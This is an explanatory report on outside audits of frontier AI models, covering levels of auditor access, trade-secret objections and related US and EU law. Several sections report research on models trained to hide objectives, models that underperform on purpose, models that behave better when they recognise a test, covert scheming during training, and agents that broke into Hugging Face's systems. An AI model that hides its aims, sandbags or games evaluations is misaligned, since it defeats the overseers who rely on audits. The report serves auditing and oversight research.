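# Confidential Outside Audits of AI Models: The Technology and the Trade-Secret Objection

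## Outside audits of AI models and the access they need

An outside audit of an AI model is an examination of the model, or of the company that trained it (the developer), by a person or organization independent of that company (the auditor). Auditors check whether the model gives dangerous answers, whether it has abilities that earlier tests missed, whether training gave it unintended aims, and whether the developer follows its own safety rules. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models keep most of the relevant details secret, so the two sides must agree on what the auditor may see before an audit can begin.

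In the summer of 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) had to agree on how to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in Google's Gemini 2.5 family. AVERI wanted to use safety questions that Google had never seen, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. Ordinarily, either the auditor sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them, or the developer sends the auditor the model, which the auditor can copy. Engineers at OpenMined, which builds software for private computation, proposed running the test in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and Google never handed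 over the model.

That settles less than it seems to, because AVERI only submitted questions and received answers, which is the shallowest kind of access an auditor can have. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that checking a system's inputs and outputs would always be better than reading its source code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) records that claim, calls it unsubstantiated, and makes the case against it that most later writers build on.

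### What there is to see inside a model

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. When someone types a question, a program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes the rows through many layers of arithmetic that combine them with the weights. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ for every input and exist only while the model is processing that input.

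The last layer gives every possible next token *i* a raw score, its logit *z<sub>i</sub>*. The program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula *p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*), picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The user sees only the tokens it picked. An auditor who can read the logits learns more from each run. For example, the auditor could see that a forbidden word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming next, even though a hundred ordinary runs would probably never have produced it. Gradients measure how much an output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. Developers use them to train models, and auditors can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail.

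Outsiders normally reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their text to the developer's servers and returns the model's response. Separate filter programs may block some questions and answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often withhold this raw "chain of thought" from ordinary customers.

### Four kinds of access

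Casper and colleagues sort access by how much of the system an auditor can examine. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and studies outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as probabilities or activations. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Outside-the-box access covers information about the model: training data, code, internal test results, and how the developer deploys it.

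Black-box access can be broader than the name suggests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the term even when the auditor can switch off the filters, read the raw chain of thought, and query earlier saved versions of the model (checkpoints) and a "helpful-only" version never trained to refuse. The boundaries between the other categories are unclear. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples as grey-box and reserve white-box for auditors who can also rewrite the formula that training optimises. A report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore gives readers little information about what the auditor could do.

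Black-box testing can show that a model has a failure by producing it, but it can't show that the model has none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Access to gradients makes the search for failures much more efficient. Several of the best attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones, which researchers then found worked on the closed models too. Access to a model's internals can also, at least in principle, provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it didn't. If the auditor finds that nothing in the activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, that is better evidence that the model won't pander in this way.

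Fine-tuning lets auditors test whether safety training has suppressed an ability without removing it, since a small number of new examples can bring a suppressed ability back. Outside-the-box material gives auditors evidence about the developer's conduct, which they cannot get by questioning the model.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot take the weights away. In their table of audit techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights, which none of the listed tests needs. But they warn that some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so keeping the weights on the developer's server isn't enough to protect them.

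### Does deeper access find more?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test of whether auditors could find an objective hidden in a model. Developers commonly train a model with the help of a second one, the reward model, which scores its answers and can have quirks of its own. The researchers invented 52 quirks, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, taught a version of Claude about them, and trained it to seek high scores at the expense of what users wanted. They then trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective. The three that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the fourth,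 which had only an API, failed despite extensive efforts.

The result is striking, but the experiment was small. Only one team lacked deep access, and the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. One technique for revealing the objective also required neither. The researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and because the concealment training had covered only replies, the text sometimes revealed the objective.

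Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. This time the trick stopped working once they trained the model to resist questioning. They found a pattern in the activations that appeared where the model was exploiting a quirk, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films, but were unsure whether it would have helped an audit team that didn't already know the answer.

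The best evidence on the other side comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had an AI auditor investigate each one with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the most successful tool, a black-box method in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as raw text. White-box tools gave a modest gain on one group of easier targets (46.9% against 40.2%) and almost none on others. One method of adjusting activations to make a model more honest cut success to 22.3%.

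Access to a model's internals doesn't help an auditor who can't interpret them. AuditBench found that tools that turned up relevant evidence on their own often failed to help the automated auditor, which under-used them or couldn't separate signal from noise. Human auditors may do better. When Anthropic tried its own pre-release audit on three deliberately sabotaging models and two benign ones, the human auditor told them apart, while the automated agent working alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. AuditBench also gave its auditor ten guesses and counted any correct one as a success, which is an easier standard to meet than certifying that a model has no hidden behaviors.

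The evidence favours deeper access more clearly when auditors are looking for hidden abilities, though here that means being able to fine-tune the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build models that underperformed on purpose and another try to spot them. Questioning the models failed. Reading their activations was more promising but also raised false alarms. Training on a single correct example of the task brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. It sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, so it works better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was deliberately underperforming.

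### Models that recognise a test

Every black-box result rests on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, published in May 2026 by Apollo Research, an auditor that specialises in AI deception, argues that this assumption no longer holds. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the chain of thought of that company's o3 model. Removing passages speculating that the situation was a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages elsewhere lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

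A model may recognize that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. This makes the chain of thought hard to interpret by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It may be worse at noticing tests, or it may notice them and no longer write it down, and an outside observer can't tell which.

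Apollo asks developers to give outside auditors, at a minimum, access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks that auditors be able to run their tests with test awareness suppressed if the developer can suppress it inside the model, and that their access be equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on. Apollo would use this access itself, so it is hardly neutral, and the activation findings it cites come from Anthropic's in-house work. But the in-house origin of those findings supports Apollo's argument for equivalent access, because an auditor who can't see activations can't check a safety claim that a developer bases on them.

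### Auditing the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo reasons that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. A finished model might meet both conditions when an earlier checkpoint did not. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to justify examining earlier checkpoints.

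Under the proposal, auditors would test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and the tasks on which the model practised, and review the developer's decisions during training, especially how it responded when it saw something alarming. If a developer repeatedly responds to bad reasoning by training on reasoning that looks better, it may end up with a model that merely hides the bad reasoning, even though each correction was sensible at the time.

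There is some evidence that checkpoints can reveal how a model's behaviour changes during training. MINT Research describes a later Apollo study of o3 that included a scenario about breaking a promise. A late checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. According to the same account, outsiders can rarely investigate such changes. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run and that training had then reinforced it. Three investigators from the auditing group METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

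Apollo acknowledges that audits would put developers' secrets at risk, and it divides those secrets into two kinds. Diffuse secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so a developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much leaves. Concentrated secrets, such as a detail of the training algorithm, fit in a few sentences. Once an auditor has understood one, no technical control can take it back, and the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

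### Grading access and grading confidence

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside auditors "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to clarify it.

- **AL1** is black-box access in the generous sense described above, with basic information about training and safeguards and at least 20 business days. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
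- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. They think developers could offer this today.
- **AL3** adds activations, gradients, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. As of January 2026, they wrote, no outside auditor had tried white-box access on a closed model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. The levels cover the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and miss a riskier one that the developer uses only internally.

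| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
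| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box for all models, records of computing use | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Unknown evasion methods; compromised hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |

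Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates.

### What auditors received in 2025 and 2026

Outside auditors mostly received API access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, partly using their own survey answers. OpenAI let auditors query GPT-5 with filters off and in helpful-only form, for two to three weeks at most. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro with filters off for three to five weeks. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai also reported helpful-only access. xAI reported providing it for more than five weeks, which seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' finding that no developer appeared to have gone beyond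 20 business days. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. None of the eight developers reported providing activations, gradients or logits, which the Code of Practice gives as examples of adequate access.

Developers have made some exceptions by giving outside testers limited grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers in Britain and the United States the scores and design of their safety filters. Testers also often get less time than the Code's 20 business days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

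When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, along with OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. METR could not determine under these terms whether continued training was simply making models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It wrote that checking this "requires deep access to internal systems".

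The most ambitious exercise so far examined the models in less depth but the companies more broadly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded from this that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (one running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it highly robust. The developers could not veto the report, but they could redact their own information or drop out silently, and METR admits that its need for good relations with them affected which redactions it contested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations still do not reach developers' live internal systems.

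Limited capacity, as well as secrecy, can hinder outside audits. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company once asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves because the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have. That is a fair reason, but a reviewer in that position can check only the evidence the developer has chosen to produce.

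The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim. Several of the claims below require the auditor to run computations on the weights or read confidential records, but none requires the auditor to take away a copy of the weights.

| Safety claim | Least access that can support it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can give a certain kind of harmful answer | Black-box, through the public interface | How often it happens in real use |
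| The model lacks a dangerous ability, assuming it does not underperform on purpose | Black-box with filters off, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought and about 20 business days | Abilities that better prompts or tools would bring out |
| The model is not hiding an ability | Fine-tuning on correct examples of the task | Whether an improvement reveals hiding or ordinary learning |
| Good behaviour in tests does not depend on recognising the test | Editing the chain of thought; activations for awareness the model does not write down | Whether current tools read activations correctly |
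| The model has no concealed objective | White-box access with samples of training data | A great deal: a failed search is evidence of absence, not proof |
| Training did not teach the model to hide misconduct | Checkpoints, training data and a record of the developer's interventions | How much intervention is too much, on which no standard exists |
| The developer followed its own safety rules for a release | Outside-the-box: decision records, internal test results and staff interviews (AAL-2) | Anything outside the areas examined |
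| The developer has no large undisclosed training runs | White-box access to all models and full computing records (AAL-3); hardware checks if the developer may be cheating (AAL-4) | Whether anyone can yet carry out such an audit |

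## What developers say they would lose, and what trade-secret law protects

Developers object to deep access even when the auditor never takes away a copy of the weights, because the weights are only one of the things they want to keep secret. They have at least seven separate concerns, and no single remedy addresses all of them. For example, a secure computer can stop an auditor from copying a file, but it can't prevent a court from later ordering the developer to publish a document.

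Public statements of the objection tend to be general. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government summary of public comments on AI accountability, warns that outside access "can jeopardize the trade secrets of AI actors" as well as the controls that prevent misuse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a more specific argument in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Publishing a secret exposes it much more than showing it to an auditor, but to make its case xAI had to explain what a rival could do with the information.

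### Seven separate worries

The most obvious worry is that someone will steal the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reports that leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A thief would get the result for nothing. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had given out copies of the weights, which auditors don't need. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary API. An auditor who sees only final answers therefore poses much the same risk as a paying customer, while one who also sees logits or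 raw reasoning has better material for distillation.

Architecture and training methods are harder to protect, because many of them are what Apollo calls concentrated secrets. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that picked up a year's worth of improvements could match the developer with a little over a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. OpenAI left the architecture of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape". An auditor could also learn some of these details from data requested for other reasons. Logits, for example, can reveal the width of a model's internal layers.

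The California case concerns training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed secrecy for the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. For example, it argued that many developers might take legal text from the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia (a free legal site) could end up with a better model, and rivals who found out would get the same data. This example isn't very persuasive, since a rival could presumably think of Justia unaided. The argument is stronger for licensed or private data, and for the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources. Privacy law may also restrict whom a developer can show user data to.

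An honest auditor may still have weak security. In August 2025 thieves stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to extract large amounts of data. An auditor that works for several developers would be a similar target, since one break-in could expose them all. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists nation-states among the likely attackers, and few small research groups could keep out a nation-state.

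Auditors' staff also change jobs and take what they know with them. Contracts can forbid them to use that knowledge or make them wait before joining a competitor, but breaches are hard to prove. xAI brought a separate case accusing OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed it because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. Developers therefore have some reason to doubt that they would do better against a competitor that hired their auditor's staff rather than their own.

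Developers also worry that secrets they share with an auditor will be passed on to others. An auditor may have to report to a regulator, the regulator may receive a public-records request, and a court may demand documents from either of them. The developer's contract with the auditor doesn't bind the regulator or the court. Developers' last worry is that by letting outsiders see a secret, they give up the right to sue anyone who misuses it.

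### Findings that embarrass

Another reason for developers to keep auditors out is that the auditors might find something bad. Bucknall and colleagues mention several motives of this kind alongside the commercial ones. A developer may keep its training data private to protect itself against copyright claims or to hide mishandling of personal data. It may also prefer to be vague about which version of a model the auditors tested, since that leaves it free to show them a safer version than the one it sells.

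One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a competitor could use the information to build a better model. A competitor could use a new training method, but it could do very little with the news that a model gives bad medical advice, although customers and regulators might care a great deal. None of the technology in the following sections can remove the risk of damaging findings, and an audit that removed it would be pointless.

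Some findings belong to both kinds. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards embarrasses the developer, and criminals can use it. The developer can reasonably ask for time to fix the fault before the auditor publishes the details, but that doesn't justify hiding that the fault existed. Redactions are hard to judge for the same reason. When METR let developers black out their own information in its report on internal AI agents, outside readers could not tell whether a given cut protected a method or a reputation.

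### Which access creates which risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out which kinds of access create which dangers. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with funding from Google, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They sort the security risks into seven categories:

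- **Model theft:** an adversary obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** an adversary learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
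- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake reveals sensitive information.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an auditor's passwords or access tokens.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the audit ends, and an attacker uses it.

Their matrix rates each combination of access and risk. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without the access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks combinations they considered not applicable.

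| Access given | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
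| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access. This is a problem for auditors because this category includes fine-tuning, the method with the best record of exposing hidden abilities. But the danger depends a good deal on how the developer sets up the access. If the auditor fine-tunes an isolated copy on the developer's machines, and the developer deletes it afterwards, the changes never reach the model that customers use. Hurel and colleagues recommend an isolated environment for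 fine-tuning.

The "high" in the first row is less alarming than it looks, since anyone can try to jailbreak a public chatbot. The last two columns matter more in practice, because stolen credentials and forgotten accounts can undermine almost any kind of access. Hurel and colleagues propose ordinary remedies, such as hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically.

The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. Most of its real-world examples don't involve auditing. They include a former Google employee charged with stealing information about its AI data centres, a contractor that left a folder of instructions for training Anthropic's models open to anyone, and a criminal chatbot built on a public model. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but it involved giving copies of the model away. Developers are therefore asking for protection against something that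 nobody has publicly documented, while the insiders and contractors who have caused trouble already have access. The lack of documented cases isn't strong evidence that audits are safe, though, because hardly any auditor has yet had deep access to a closed model.

### The auditor's secrets

Auditors have secrets too, including their test questions. Even a developer that knows only the test method may be able to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test, a public procedure, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

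Auditors already limit their tests because questions sent through a developer's API might leak. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private puzzles. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify this.

They put the conflict formally. Call the developer *M* (for model owner) and the auditor *E* (for evaluator). Each knows a set of information, *I<sub>M</sub>* and *I<sub>E</sub>*, and the two sets may overlap. Each has a private set, *P<sub>M</sub>* ⊂ *I<sub>M</sub>* and *P<sub>E</sub>* ⊂ *I<sub>E</sub>*, which the other side doesn't know and which its owner wants to keep that way:

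*P<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *I<sub>E</sub>* = ∅ and *P<sub>E</sub>* ∩ *I<sub>M</sub>* = ∅

Each also has a required set, containing what it needs from the other side for the audit to go ahead: *R<sub>E</sub>* ⊂ *I<sub>M</sub>* for the auditor and *R<sub>M</sub>* ⊂ *I<sub>E</sub>* for the developer. There is a privacy problem if one side requires something that the other wants to keep private, so that at least one of these intersections contains something:

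*P<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>E</sub>* ≠ ∅ or *P<sub>E</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>M</sub>* ≠ ∅

If both do, there is a mutual privacy problem. "Information" here includes access to a model or dataset, and assurances, such as that what the other side has handed over is accurate.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model recognises safety tests, and plans to look for signs of this in its activations.

| | Developer (*M*) | Auditor (*E*) |
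|---|---|---|
| Private set *P* | Weights, architecture, activations | Test questions, scoring method |
| Required set *R* | The questions as sent (to check that the auditor stays within the agreed limits), evidence of good security | Activations during the test, identity of the model version |

The auditor needs to see the model's activations, which the developer wants to keep secret, and the developer needs to see the test questions, which the auditor wants to keep secret. Identifying the model version causes no conflict, because the developer can label each version with an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about how the model works.

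The two sides could resolve the conflicts by asking for less. The auditor may not need the activations, only the result of an agreed calculation on them, such as a score for how strongly the model seems to recognise a test. The developer may not need to read the questions if a program that both sides trust can check them against the agreed limits. In both cases the private set stays the same and the required set shrinks until the two no longer overlap. Most of the technology in the following sections uses some version of this approach. However, the formalism treats each item as either known or unknown, whereas secrets can leak a little at a time. An auditor who collects enough harmless-looking scores may be able to work out something that the developer meant to keep secret.

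Some question whether auditors should hide their methods. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they think auditors could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and better information, without losing their independence. They also point out that developers have more bargaining power, because outside audits are mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes an auditor's terms can decline the audit. A badly written legal duty could give auditors too much power instead and leave the developer's model exposed.

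### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. California's law is much the same. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it or have easy access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

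Weights and unpublished training methods easily fit these definitions. A mixture of public data can fit too, because both systems protect a secret combination of parts that are not secret individually. It is less clear that a damaging test result fits, because the developer mostly fears how customers and regulators would react, and competitors would gain little by using the result.

Trade-secret law requires a developer to take only reasonable steps to protect its secrets, not perfect ones. xAI told the court that its employees sign confidentiality agreements, that it limits access to datasets by role and by time, and that it runs simulated security breaches. A developer could apply all of these measures to an auditor. A court might well decide that a developer hadn't taken reasonable steps if it gave auditors unrestricted access to its systems without a contract. But a developer that gives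 named people limited access under a written duty of confidence is treating them much as it treats its own staff.

A confidential audit would largely avoid the loss of legal protection that developers worry about. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners lose their property right in a secret if they disclose it to people who have no obligation to protect it. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers and contractors who have that obligation, and American and European law forbid those recipients to breach it by using or passing on the secret. Courts rely on the same principle when they order companies to show documents to their opponents under restrictions. xAI cited one such order, from the copyright case *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, as evidence that training data is a trade secret. The order also suggests that a developer can let hostile outsiders inspect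 its data without giving up its rights.

Legal protection has limits that matter for the other six worries. A court can award damages or order someone to stop using a secret, but it can't make the information secret again. The law also lets competitors discover the same thing independently. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The EU directive has an exception for people who reveal misconduct to protect the general public interest.

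### When forced disclosure becomes a taking

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that this can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides, and it objected when the agency gained the power to publish the data and use it in assessing rivals' products. The Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before that period, and after it companies knew in advance what the agency might do with their data and could decide whether registration was worth it. Even for data submitted during that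 period, Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation, not to block the agency.

Courts usually judge such claims by the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal. They consider the economic harm to the owner, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Companies sometimes win, as in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients to the state and allowed the state to publish them. The companies had guarded their recipes closely, and publication would have destroyed the recipes' value as secrets.

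The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result more recently in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report on their prices, and can publish trade secrets from those reports where the public interest requires it. The trade association PhRMA argued that every such disclosure would be a taking. The court found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported this. Judge Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection there. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have protected expectations in their trade secrets at all. In June 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's view on whether to take the case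 (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A ruling could also affect AI developers as they become subject to more rules.

xAI asked for a stricter test. It argued that the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret, so a law that forces publication takes the whole property and is automatically a taking. The difficulty with this is that *Monsanto*, which the takings-law blog inversecondemnation describes as the Supreme Court's only decision on takings of trade secrets, applied *Penn Central*. xAI argued in the alternative that it should win under that test as well. Its best point may be about timing. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, but California enacted it only in September 2024, so xAI had built its first models before it could have known about the rule.

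In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. LawAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, which doesn't help xAI's case, and that xAI had posted a brief one that it said revealed no trade secrets. xAI feared that California would demand more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the required summary to an ingredient label and stresses that developers need not hand over datasets or source code. xAI argued its appeal on November 18, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found no published decision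 as of November 28.

All these disputes concern either what the government might do with a secret after receiving it or a duty to publish the secret. A law that required developers to admit auditors under a strict duty of confidence would leave most of a secret's commercial value intact, so a takings claim against it looks weaker, although none of these cases decided that question. The claim would be stronger if the law let a regulator publish what the auditors saw, and strongest if the government promised confidentiality and then broke its promise. Judge Bernal's ruling suggests that a developer who goes to court over an audit will have to identify the particular dataset or method at stake and explain how a competitor would gain from it.

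## Restricted interfaces and remote execution

The simplest way to protect a model during an audit is to leave it on the developer's computers and control what the auditor can do with it. In structured access, the developer builds an interface with a fixed set of functions, such as reading logits, fine-tuning the model or querying a version with its filters off, and decides which of them each auditor can use. In remote execution, the auditor writes a program, the owner of the model or data reads and approves it, and the program runs on the owner's machines and sends back only the approved result. Remote execution is more flexible because auditors aren't limited to the functions an interface's designers planned for, but the owner has to review every program.

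### From GPT-3 to research interfaces

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the model without letting them copy it. Publishing part of a system and holding back the rest tends to work badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who found a substitute online could use the whole chatbot, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. A developer also can't recall a file once it is published, but it can close the account of someone using a model it hosts.

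Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API so that the company could watch for misuse and block offenders. Such a system needs use controls, which limit who can use the model and for what. It also needs modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those limits. Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse, but saw that the same approach could help outside researchers. They could upload a tool for analysing the model's internals, and the developer could run it and send back the results.

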